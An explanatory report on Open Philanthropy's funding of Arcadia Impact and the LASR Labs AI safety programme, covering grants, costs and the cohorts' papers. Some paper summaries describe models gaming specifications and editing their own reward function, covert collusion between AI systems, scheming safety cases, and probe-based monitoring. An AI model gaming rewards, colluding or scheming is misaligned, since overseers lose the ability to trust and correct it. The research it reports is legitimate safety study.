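# Open Philanthropy's funding of Arcadia Impact and LASR Labs

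## The funder, the charity and how LASR Labs works

London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs is a full-time programme for people who want to move into technical AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Participants work in London for about three months in teams of three or four. Each team works under an experienced researcher and writes a paper. Arcadia Impact, a London charity, runs the programme. Arcadia's main funder is Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy also made a grant directly to LASR Labs in 2024. LASR Labs is unrelated to the UK government's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which has the same acronym.

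Funders call this kind of spending field-building, which means paying to increase the number and skill of people working on a problem. The results are hard to attribute, because a participant who publishes a paper and then finds a job in AI safety might have done both without LASR Labs, and LASR Labs might have gone ahead without the grant. The aim is to estimate the grant's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money. The years before 2024 are relevant because a version of the programme already existed then and participants were unpaid.

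### Open Philanthropy and its capacity-building team

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a US charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). For most of its history, its people worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). They investigated and recommended grants, and the foundation provided most of the money, which is why the word "recommended" appears in nearly every notice of an Open Philanthropy grant.

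Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014. Donors other than Good Ventures had supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that by that point in 2025, but many outsiders still thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing. Staff also felt that "Open" no longer fitted. In its early years the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but it became less transparent as it grew.

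Programmes became funds that outside donors can join. Each fund now has its own set of featured grants in place of a shared central database, which matters to anyone tracing a small grant. Open Philanthropy's notices of the early Arcadia grants and the 2024 grant to LASR Labs were already brief. They included an amount, a purpose and a focus area, but not why staff thought the money well spent or what they expected to come of it.

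Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team handled most of the grants that concern Arcadia. A global catastrophic risk is one that could endanger billions of people, and the team concentrates on biosecurity and advanced AI. It was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", and many of its grantees come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* described the team's work as finding and supporting people who are, or could become, "helpful partners, critics, and grantees". It reported that the team had made more than 1,270 grants, worth more than $440 million in total. The average was roughly $350,000 a grant, so the early awards to Arcadia were of ordinary size for the team.

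Since the renaming, Coefficient Giving's page *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* has listed the team's programme director, Eli Rose, as the fund's lead. The fund supports research fellowships, field-building and career changes. Its stated totals are more than 250 grants and $400 million, so they cannot cover the same set of grants as the count of 1,270.

### From London Effective Altruism Hub to Arcadia Impact

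Joe Hardie, now co-director of Arcadia, started an effective altruism group as a student at the University of Sussex and through it met people who wanted to organise such groups full-time after graduating. Open Philanthropy was offering money for that work. Hardie told Gergő Gaspar, who interviews leaders of field-building organisations, that the team won its first Open Philanthropy funding while its work was still informal and set up a proper organisation a few months later. Hardie had not thought of community building as a career before then. This is a founder's recollection, but it is fairly direct evidence that Arcadia would not have existed without Open Philanthropy, or at least not in the same form. It is much weaker evidence that LASR Labs, which other people started, depended on the funder.

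According to an undated notice, Open Philanthropy recommended $125,000 to found an organisation that would help effective altruism organisers at top London universities. The description fits Arcadia, but the recipient's name does not appear, so the match is a guess.

The first grant that certainly went to the organisation dates from November 2022, when it was called London Effective Altruism Hub (LEAH). Good Ventures' *London Effective Altruism Hub* gives the sum as $445,000, for a coworking space and for effective altruism groups at Imperial College, University College London, King's College and the London School of Economics. In November 2023, the organisation received £318,410 ($405,254 at the time) for almost the same purposes, though Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact* mentions AI safety groups as well as effective altruism ones.

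The charity changed its name within the following weeks, or had just done so. Around the start of January 2024, Arcadia Impact announced that it had existed for over a year as London EA Hub and had recently rebranded. It then had three projects, none of them a full-time research programme: support for the four universities' effective altruism groups, the coworking space (which kept the LEAH name), and Safe AI London, which ran reading groups and introductory events on AI safety.

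Arcadia did not become a registered charity until 27 February 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Arcadia Impact* entry in the official register for England and Wales. Four trustees were appointed the same day. Arcadia is a charitable incorporated organisation, and Open Charities' *Arcadia Impact* lists its charity number as 1212323. Its first object is to educate the public about catastrophic and global risks, particularly those from artificial intelligence, through programmes, workshops and research. Its second includes providing free or low-cost office space to other charities. Because the 2022, 2023 and 2024 grants predate the registered charity, accounts filed with the Commission are unlikely to show how Arcadia spent them.

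### AI Safety Hub Labs, 2023

LASR Labs grew out of a different organisation, AI Safety Hub. While Julia Karbing directed AI Safety Hub, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $203,959 for its initial development and for contractors. A further £37,359 (about $47,359) went to its Labs programme, which Open Philanthropy described as matching students with mentors while the students researched AI safety questions. The notice for this grant has no award date and shows only that the money came after some support in September 2022. All three grants came under Open Philanthropy's focus area for risks from advanced AI, not its capacity-building team.

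In the summer of 2023, AI Safety Hub Labs ran five teams for 12 weeks, part-time or full-time. The organisers could not pay anyone, which AI Safety Hub attributed to "funding constraints". It is unclear whether the £37,359 had arrived by then or went towards this round. The write-up lists 22 participants in teams of four or five, each supervised by a more senior researcher. One team tested whether language models learn to deceive a biased evaluator, and another worked out a formal definition of collusion between learning agents. A third examined a method for telling from a model's internal activations whether a sentence is true. A fourth compared 17 ways of specifying a task in reinforcement learning, and the fifth studied which features a language model comes to rely on during fine-tuning.

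By the time of the write-up, workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had accepted three of the five papers, and the other two were under review. By spring 2024, four of the five teams had work accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR, another leading conference. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference and are usually easier to get into.

By April 2024 the programme had its present name and was recruiting for the summer. By mid-2025 it was one of Arcadia's main programmes.

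### Selection

Hardie told Gaspar that the application process has three stages: a CV with a few written answers, a coding test for those who pass, and finally an interview. People read the first-stage forms, with help from contractors. For the winter 2027 round, applications closed on 20 September 2026 and offers were due in November.

About 500 people applied to a round that had just closed when Hardie spoke. The interview is undated, but its details point to the summer 2025 round, which had a deadline of 26 April 2025. Hardie did not say how many places there were. If the round was the size of the one in summer 2024, which had five teams of about four, roughly one applicant in 25 got in. Being this selective is good for the papers but makes the programme's effect harder to measure, since the people who get in tend to have other ways into the field.

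LASR Labs has raised its entry requirements. For summer 2024 it wanted strong quantitative skills and "at least some machine learning experience". That October, in a message to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, Erin Robertson asked for about two years in a relevant postgraduate programme or industry job (*AI safety research programme LASR Labs*, 2024). From summer 2025 LASR Labs said it was looking for machine learning engineering experience, and added research ability to the list. It has never set a formal minimum. Participants have included undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety research.

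Hardie says that most participants, though new to the research, arrive with a good understanding of AI safety and already want to work on it, and that many have taken an introductory reading course. Hardie thought this might be because of where the programme advertises. It could raise or lower an estimate of the programme's counterfactual effect, because such people can contribute quickly but are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

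### The thirteen weeks

The winter 2027 round runs from 11 January to 9 April. It opens with a week called week 0, in which participants study and criticise a handful of proposed projects (about twelve in summer 2024), asking how each project's results would reduce a risk. The organisers reason that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, and that the judgement needed to tell them apart often takes years to develop. At the end of the week participants state their preferences, and staff match them into teams of three or four. In 2023 everyone got one of their top-rated projects.

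Teams spend the remaining twelve weeks on research and writing. Staff manage the teams and offer workshops on writing and engineering, talks by safety researchers, and career coaching. In summer 2024 they also offered machine learning lessons and pair programming, and everything was optional except the sessions meant to keep teams to their plans. In its more recent calls for applicants, LASR Labs promises guidance on automating research work.

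At the end of the programme, each team posts its paper as a preprint or submits it to a workshop or conference. Preprints appear online without peer review, so a team can meet the programme's target without any outside reviewer having approved its work. The number of acceptances is therefore more informative than the number of submissions, which mostly shows that the teams finished.

LASR Labs also uses the fixed end point to distinguish itself from similar programmes, such as MATS and the Pivotal Research Fellowship. It contrasts its format with individual mentorship and open-ended exploration, and recommends the programme to people who like working in a group.

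Supervisors come mainly from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, the government body that tests advanced AI models), the safety company Apollo Research and British universities. Of nine recent supervisors LASR Labs names, three work at AISI and one, Andrew Draganov, works at Arcadia itself. Another, Felix Hofstätter of Apollo, took part in the unpaid 2023 round, on the team that studied deception.

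Participants work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) rather than in Arcadia's own office. LISA also houses Apollo and training programmes such as ARENA and Pivotal. It is a separate charity, and in January 2024 Arcadia said that the two had no official connection and had not collaborated on any project. They share a funder. Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* records £1,268,000 (about $1,647,005) in general support in March 2025, after a grant in July 2024. The amount LASR Labs pays for its desks is not public. If LISA charges less than the space costs, its grants cover part of the expense of each cohort, and a total based only on Arcadia's and LASR Labs' grants would leave that part out.

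### Support for participants

The 2023 round of LASR Labs was unpaid. For its twelve-week programme in summer 2024, LASR Labs advertised travel expenses and free lunch and dinner on weekdays, but the call for applications did not mention a stipend. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* describes a grant of £230,010 for the programme, dated April 2024, the month applications were due. The grant might have paid for a stipend, but the later calls for applications don't show whether it did.

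The first stipend on record is £11,000, which LASR Labs offered in October 2024 for the thirteen-week round starting the following February, along with food, office space and travel. The stipend was the same for summer 2025 and, according to LASR Labs, for summer 2026. For winter 2027 it is £15,000, plus flights. Over thirteen weeks, that is a rise from about £850 to about £1,150 a week. LASR Labs also gives more help with visas than it did. In 2024 foreign participants had to arrange their own, with letters of recommendation from the organisers, but the programme now supports them through a government exchange scheme.

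Four of the five unpaid teams got their papers accepted, so pay was evidently not necessary for producing papers. It probably matters more for who can apply. Students with a free summer can work unpaid, at least if someone else covers their rent, but most engineers who would have to give up a salary cannot, and Arcadia increasingly wants experienced people like them. No one has published a comparison of applicants before and after the stipend was introduced, so this effect is plausible but unmeasured.

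## The April 2024 grant and the summer 2024 research teams

Open Philanthropy recommended an April 2024 grant of £230,010 (about $288,732 at the time) to LASR Labs for a fellowship that helps people move into full-time AI safety careers. The stated purpose does not mention papers. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, whereas it had filed the earlier grants to AI Safety Hub under risks from advanced AI. Its three-sentence notice does not include a budget or the number of participants or rounds the grant would cover.

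The grant's named recipient is LASR Labs, not Arcadia. LASR Labs was missing from the list of projects that Arcadia published around the start of January 2024, but by October Open Philanthropy counted it among the Arcadia projects it funded. The programme most likely joined the charity between those dates, though neither organisation seems to have announced when. In a job advert on Escape the City, Arcadia treats the summer 2024 cohort as its own, but it wrote the advert at least a year later. Manifund's *LEAH Coworking Space* lists Erin Robertson, who ran the summer round with Charlie Griffin, as a member of Arcadia's staff, so the two organisations may have shared people before they merged.

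It is also unclear whether the £230,010 went only on the summer round, which ran from 1 July to 20 September 2024, though the dates suggest that most of it did. LASR Labs closed applications on 24 April and planned to send offers on 31 May, so the organisers could have waited for the money before committing to anyone. The next round did not start until 10 February 2025, by which time Open Philanthropy had made a further grant to Arcadia that covered LASR Labs. LASR Labs offered stipends of £11,000 each for that round. Stipends for 16 people at that rate would have come to £176,000, more than three-quarters of the April grant, so the grant could hardly have paid for both rounds in full.

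### Cost per participant

LASR Labs does not seem to have published a headcount for the summer round, but the author lists on the round's five papers show 16 participants in four teams, one of which wrote two papers. The number of participants could be slightly higher. Jacek Karwowski, who co-wrote one paper and gave the University of Oxford as an affiliation, may have been a seventeenth, and the lists would miss anyone who left early.

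With 16 participants, the grant comes to about £14,400 a person, or £46,000 a paper. If there were 20, it would be £11,500 a person. These figures are correct only if the grant paid for this round alone, and they exclude other contributions, such as supervisors' time and any discount on LISA's desks.

Twelve weeks of the advertised travel and meals would cost far less than £14,400. The rest may have gone on salaries, desks, computing or unadvertised stipends. Participants seem to have been happy with the programme. LASR Labs reported an average score of 9.25 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it, but did not say how many answered.

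### The cohort's papers

LASR Labs says that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers, and publication records confirm at least four of the acceptances. The unpaid 2023 round did almost as well, so acceptances alone are weak evidence that the funding improved the research.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, studied specification gaming, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it properly. Earlier researchers had produced this behaviour by training models on a series of flawed tasks. The LASR team found that four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, could do it without that training, by reflecting on their earlier attempts. In the version for the SoLaR workshop, they also reported that using such reflection during training made GPT-4o-mini more likely to learn to cheat, even to the point of editing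 its own reward function. In the version for the SafeGenAi workshop, they wrote only that reflection may have this effect, and that the model edited its reward function in very rare cases. Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research is the only author from outside LASR Labs and probably supervised the team. In the acknowledgements, the team also thanked Robertson and Griffin for their guidance.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) is about covert collusion between AI systems. Nandi Schoots and Dylan Cope supervised the team, and the paper appeared in December 2025 at IJCNLP-AACL, a natural language processing conference.

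One team wrote two papers under Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research. In one of them, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, fall into regions. Small changes within a region barely affect the model's output, but the output changes sharply at the boundary. The regions become more distinct with training and in larger models, and similar prompts tend to fall in the same region. Janiak and colleagues presented the work at SciForDL, a workshop on scientific methods for understanding deep learning.

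### Sparse autoencoders

The team's other paper and the cohort's fifth, *A is for Absorption*, both test sparse autoencoders, a tool for working out which concepts a language model represents. Reading single neurons does not work well because one neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, and that these directions overlap, so the model can represent more concepts than it has neurons.

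A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these directions again. It takes an activation $a$ and computes a much longer list of numbers,

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}a + b_{enc}),$$

where $\sigma$ typically turns negative values into zeros. It then uses the list to rebuild the original activation:

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}.$$

The entries of $f$ are called latents, and a latent fires when it is above zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding $a$ accurately and for using few latents at a time. Researchers hope each latent will then correspond to one concept a person can recognise.

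Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, asked whether real activations are just loose collections of SAE latents. They moved a real activation from an early layer of GPT-2 small step by step towards a target and recorded the step at which the final layer's activations changed fastest, repeating this 1,000 times for each kind of target. The average was step 41 when the target was another real activation and step 52 when it was a random point. For targets built from latents that fire about as often as the real ones, it was step 50. When the team also copied how the latents' directions relate to one another, the average fell to step 43, close to that for real activations.

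The relations between latents therefore seem to matter. In a second test, however, even the better imitation was less resistant to small disturbances than real activations. Petrova and colleagues presented these results at ATTRIB, a workshop on tracing the causes of model behaviour.

### *A is for Absorption*

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified a way latents can mislead the people who interpret them. The team confirms in its summary of the paper that it did the work for LASR Labs in 2024, under Joseph Bloom of Decode Research. The participants were David Chanin, James Wilken-Smith, Tomáš Dulka and Hardik Bhatnagar.

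Researchers already knew about feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder divides a general concept among several latents, as when "maths" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". In one autoencoder, the team found one latent for words beginning with a lower-case l and another for words beginning with a capital L. This kind of splitting does little harm because both latents are easy to find and interpret.

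Feature absorption is more troublesome. A latent appears to track a general concept but stays silent in some cases where the concept is present, because a more specific latent has taken over its job. Suppose that one latent represents "starts with S" and another represents the word "short". On the word "short", the autoencoder can fire both, or it can build the information about the letter into the "short" latent and leave the general one off:

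| On the word "short" | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" latent | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" latent | 1 | 1 |
| Total that the training penalty applies to | 2 | 1 |
| Rebuilt activation | exact | exact |

Absorption halves the penalty on this word and costs nothing in accuracy. Chanin and colleagues proved a general version. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts are present, $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption from 0 to 1, the expected penalty is

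$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

The penalty falls as absorption increases, as long as the specific concept sometimes occurs. If "starts with S" applies to 25% of inputs and "short" applies to 5%, full absorption cuts the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof assumes a particular form for the autoencoder's weights, so it does not establish that training would produce them. The team tested this with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. Absorption appeared when one concept could occur only alongside a more general one, at the same rates of 5% and 25%. A weaker form appeared even when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

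### The first-letter test

To look for absorption in a real language model, the team needed a concept with an undisputed right answer for every input, so they chose the first letters of words. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, solved examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give, and recorded the model's activations at the new word.

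For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples) on 80% of the words and kept the other 20% for testing. They then picked the latent whose direction was closest to the probe's and compared how well the two recognised words with that letter. They repeated this for more than 200 autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a set that Google DeepMind had published.

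None of the autoencoders matched the probes. In those that used the fewest latents at a time, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In those that used the most, the letter latents missed fewer words but were wrong more often. An intermediate setting did best on average, but the best setting differed from letter to letter.

The "short" example comes from one of these autoencoders. Its latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, and scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. In a sample prompt, it fired on every S word except "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fired instead. Latent 1085's direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe as latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied roughly the same amount of "starts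 with S".

The team then switched off latents one at a time to check whether the model used this information. Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than switching off any other. After they removed the part of latent 1085 that pointed in the probe's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

To measure how common this was, they counted a case as absorption if the probe detected the letter, all the main latents for that letter were inactive, and one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. They calculated the rate by dividing this count by the number of words the probe had classified correctly. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and presented the rates in graphs without giving a single overall figure. Absorption was more common in larger autoencoders and in those that used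 fewer latents at a time. It also appeared in autoencoders that the team trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

A safety team that relied on a "deception" latent could therefore miss deceptive cases without warning. We don't know how often that would happen, because the evidence from language models covers one spelling task and three small models, and deception may not break down into specific cases as neatly as first letters break down into words. The measure also works only in Gemma's first 18 layers, because after that the model has moved the letter information elsewhere. Even in those layers, it probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent fires weakly. Chanin and colleagues suggested several remedies but did not test them.

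### Later work and credit

Chanin and Bloom later co-wrote SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders published at ICML, another leading machine learning conference, in 2025. Other researchers also studied the problem of general and specific concepts that year. According to *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which introduces tools for larger tests on artificial data, these studies were small and each used its own artificial model, so their results are hard to compare. The criticism applies to the four-concept experiment but not to the tests on Gemma. *SynthSAEBench* also cites a 2025 finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that sparse autoencoders do worse than supervised probes, which agrees with the first-letter results.

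*A is for Absorption* was accepted to the main NeurIPS conference, where Chanin and colleagues were scheduled to give a talk on 4 December 2025. This is much stronger evidence of quality than the paper's acceptance at a workshop on interpretable AI a year earlier. Only part of the credit belongs to the April grant, though, because the work continued after the programme. The final paper lists an author, Satvik Golechha, who was not on the 2024 version. *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, which proves that the pressure to use few latents leads to absorption, came from the winter 2024–25 cohort of MATS, a different training programme. Chanin also had other research experience. ML Anthology's publication list, *Chanin, David*, includes a separate paper at the main NeurIPS conference in 2024.

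## The October 2024 and June 2025 grants to Arcadia Impact

In October 2024, Arcadia received £1,256,600 (about $1,635,580 at the time), nearly four times its November 2023 grant. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant for the LEAH coworking space, effective altruism groups in London, and AI safety community projects "including" LASR Labs and Safe AI London. Good Ventures' notice uses the same wording, so the grant may also cover AI safety projects that neither organisation named. Neither published a split between these purposes, so LASR Labs' share is unknown. They also gave no end date.

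In an interview with Gaspar that seems to date from spring or early summer 2025, Hardie put Arcadia's core budget for the year at about $1.6 million, not counting a few projects. That is almost exactly the dollar value of the October 2024 grant, so the grant probably paid for about a year of Arcadia's core work, though Hardie did not say which grants made up the budget.

Stipends give a rough lower limit on what LASR Labs needed. At £11,000 each, stipends for 20 people cost £220,000, nearly all of the April 2024 grant. Stipends for one cohort of that size would have used about a sixth of the October grant, and stipends for two would have used about a third. These figures exclude any spending on salaries, food, desks or computing. LASR Labs ran two cohorts in 2025 but has not published how many people took part in either.

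### Staff and dependence on one funder

Arcadia had seven full-time staff when Hardie spoke to Gaspar. Hardie handled operations, and the other co-director, Erin Robertson, worked mostly on LASR Labs with one colleague. The remaining four each looked after a different programme or group of programmes. LASR Labs therefore accounted for a little under a third of Arcadia's staff.

Hardie called Open Philanthropy a solid grantmaker and said that a relationship of several years had helped create trust. Open Philanthropy had never rejected an Arcadia proposal outright, but it had given less than Arcadia requested for some items, which Hardie did not name. The partial funding suggests that its staff judged the programmes one by one and that a private breakdown of the October grant exists.

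Hardie thought the main drawback was the risk of relying on one funder, which might change its priorities or pull out. Arcadia wanted other donors but found them hard to get. If Open Philanthropy had declined to fund it in October 2024, Arcadia would probably have had to cut programmes, since it had no obvious replacement for a sum close to its annual core budget. LASR Labs might have survived in a smaller or unpaid form, as it had in 2023.

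Arcadia sends the funder an application with its plans, a report on the past year, and links to longer reports on each project. These documents would answer many of the open questions about spending, but they do not appear to be public. Hardie advised other applicants to lead with their biggest successes because grantmakers are short of time. This is sensible, but a funder that reads mainly the first page will learn more about the best papers than about the typical participant.

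### Arcadia's other programmes

Open Philanthropy named Safe AI London in the October grant, but by the time of the interview it was mainly a website and a newsletter. Hardie said Arcadia had done less with it than planned because staff were busy with other work. Arcadia may have spent little of the grant on Safe AI London, unless it spent heavily in the first few months.

The AI Safety Engineering Taskforce recruits experienced software engineers, many of them new to AI safety, for practical projects. In the first project, they contributed to Inspect, AISI's open-source software for testing models. The Orion AI Governance Initiative is for students with a policy background. It offers a full-time week on how AI works and how governments might regulate it, then two weeks of project work. It also runs a mentoring scheme, and in summer 2025 it was placing two interns at think tanks.

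Impact Research Groups is a part-time, eight-week programme, mostly for undergraduates. A recent round had about 40 participants, who could choose animal welfare, global health or biosecurity as well as AI. People at the LEAH office work on a similar mix of causes. More than half of them are the only person there from their organisation, and Arcadia's staff work there too.

### The June 2025 grant and the AI Governance Taskforce

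Open Philanthropy made a further grant of £401,027 (about $540,344) in June 2025 for a part-time research fellowship in AI governance, the study of the laws, policies and institutions that could make AI safer. This figure is less certain than the October one because a notice on Open Philanthropy's own site is hard to find. The description fits Arcadia's AI Governance Taskforce, which is separate from its engineering programme.

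The Taskforce is remote and lasts 12 weeks, at eight hours a week. *Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce 2026* (Ogar, 2026) describes it as a programme for experienced professionals who want to move into the field from careers such as law, engineering or public policy. They work in teams of four under a team leader, and an outside expert sets the direction of the research. Each participant works about 96 hours in total, less than a fifth of what a LASR participant would work in 13 full-time weeks.

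Participants are unpaid, but some of the money probably went to team leaders. In *Research Team Leads (x4)*, a job advert that closed on 13 July 2025, Arcadia Impact offered up to four people £30 to £40 an hour to lead one or two teams each. Even if all four worked 40 hours a week at the top rate, their pay for a 12-week round would be £76,800. The grant would cover five rounds of their pay, so it probably also paid for permanent staff, or for more than a year of the programme.

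The Taskforce was already running before the June 2025 grant. Good Ancestors' *AI Governance Summer Fellowship* describes a 2024–25 partnership with the Taskforce that led to two research projects, one on how Pacific island nations could use their combined votes at the United Nations to influence AI rules. The grant may have let Arcadia run the Taskforce more often. Arcadia recruited for at least three rounds in 2026, in winter, summer and autumn.

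Several papers came out of the Taskforce that year. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Papadatos and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's written argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. The Taskforce managed the project. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) drew on 14 expert interviews to study whether public information could reveal that people had lost control of an AI system. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, advised on the paper.

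For summer 2026, Arcadia Impact advertised six projects, to run from 1 June to 21 August. At least three led to papers dated August:

- Schwab, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, compared AI rules outside the leading AI powers and asked local experts to check the findings.
- Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, combined a mapping exercise with expert interviews.
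- *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) assessed the capabilities needed to handle an AI emergency against a library of scenarios. The team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort literature and help draft the text.

This is a good completion rate for people working one day a week, but it does not show that the papers influenced any government. It is also hard to say how much of the work the June grant paid for. The crisis-planning team declared that it had received no direct funding, as one would expect of volunteers, but it also thanked the Taskforce's staff for their support. Caio Machado and Heather Frase, the outside experts advertised for the other two projects, also helped design the studies and are co-authors.

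### Adding up the grants

| Grant | Pounds | Dollars at the time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, to LASR Labs | £230,010 | $288,732 | Fellowship for people moving into AI safety |
| October 2024, to Arcadia | £1,256,600 | $1,635,580 | Office, effective altruism groups, and AI safety projects including LASR Labs |
| June 2025, to Arcadia | £401,027 | $540,344 | Part-time AI governance fellowship |
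| Total | £1,887,637 | $2,464,656 | |

Of the three grants, which total about $2.46 million, only the April grant of £230,010 (12% of the total in pounds) was for LASR Labs alone. The October grant also had to support an office and student groups. LASR Labs' share of the three grants was therefore at least £230,010 but less than £1,486,610, the sum of the April and October grants.

The Arcadia and LASR Labs total is not a total for AI safety either, because it includes money for effective altruism groups and for an office where some people work on animal welfare or global health, and it leaves out grants to neighbouring organisations that do similar work. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) teaches the machine learning engineering needed for technical safety jobs. It received £245,895 in July 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, and £845,790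 in January 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. LISA received the £1,268,000 mentioned earlier. These three grants come to about £2.36 million, more than the Arcadia and LASR Labs total.

No later grant to Arcadia is easy to find, but the organization almost certainly received more money from somewhere. If the October grant covered about a year, it would have run out around the end of 2025, and LASR Labs has since recruited for further rounds and raised its stipend to £15,000. With the central grants database gone, the lack of a notice is only weak evidence about whether Coefficient Giving is still the main funder.

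Arcadia's first accounts should show its total income and spending, but may not separate LASR Labs from the rest. In February 2026, the Charity Commission still listed Arcadia as recently registered, with no update due until ten months after the end of its first financial period. If that period was the twelve months after registration, the accounts are due around the end of December 2026.

### LASR Labs cohorts in 2025 and 2026

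LASR Labs scheduled two cohorts a year in 2025 and 2026. The spring 2025 cohort began on 10 February, and the summer one ran from 28 July to 24 October. The winter 2026 cohort had six supervisors. Its topics included evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it) and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. The summer 2026 cohort was scheduled for 20 July to 16 October.

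Papers are harder to match to these cohorts than to the 2024 one. LASR Labs listed all five summer 2024 papers by title when it advertised the summer 2025 round. In its call for summer 2026, it gave an acceptance rate for spring 2025 but no titles.

LASR Labs reports three papers at the main NeurIPS 2025 conference, one of them as an oral presentation, and a best-paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop. It also says that NeurIPS accepted half of the spring 2025 cohort's papers. Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, a recruitment message to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, also credited the oral presentation to that cohort.

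That last detail is probably wrong. *A is for Absorption*, which had a talk at NeurIPS in December 2025, began in the summer 2024 cohort. If LASR Labs had only one oral presentation that year, as its own count implies, that presentation came from the 2024 cohort. The other two papers would then most likely come from spring 2025. The summer 2025 cohort could not have contributed because it started after the main conference's May submission deadline.

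Two acceptances would also fit the claim about half the papers if the spring cohort wrote four, though LASR Labs has not said how many it wrote. A 50% acceptance rate is a good result for people new to the field. But with four papers, one different decision would have changed the rate to 25% or 75%, so it is a poor guide to what later cohorts will achieve.

The best-paper award is harder to check because LASR Labs names neither the paper nor the workshop. ICML 2025 took place in July, before the summer cohort began, so the paper must have come from spring 2025 or earlier.

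### Detecting high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025), a paper on monitoring posted in June 2025, almost certainly came from the spring 2025 cohort. LASR Labs funded the four first authors, who downloaded two of their datasets on 26 March, in the middle of the round. The last author, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov of the University of Cambridge, is a LASR supervisor. The team thanked its reviewers but did not name a conference, so the paper may or may not be one of the NeurIPS papers.

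Companies that run chatbots may want to know when a conversation could lead to serious harm, such as when a user asks for medical advice. They can have a second language model read every conversation, but this is expensive. McKenzie and colleagues tested a cheaper method, a probe that reads the activations the chatbot has already computed. They chose probes over sparse autoencoders partly because of the reliability problems that *A is for Absorption* had found, so the 2024 cohort's work influenced the next cohort's.

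The team took activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B, a large model from Meta. Each token, a word or part of a word, has its own activation $a_s$, and the probe has to combine them into one score. The team tried six ways of doing this, including taking the average and using only the last token. The one they adopted, the attention probe, computes a weighted average,

$$p = \sigma\left(\sum_s w_s\,(\theta_v \cdot a_s)\right),$$

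where $\theta_v \cdot a_s$ measures how high the stakes look at token $s$, and the weight $w_s$ sets how much that token counts. The probe learns both from examples. The function $\sigma$ here converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

To create training examples, the team had GPT-4o invent high- and low-stakes situations and write messages a user might send in each. They removed ambiguous cases, as well as messages that a simple word count could classify, so that the probe would not just learn to spot words like "trivial". They then tested the probe on about 6,500 examples that differed a great deal from the training data. These came from six existing datasets and included medical notes, mental health conversations and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

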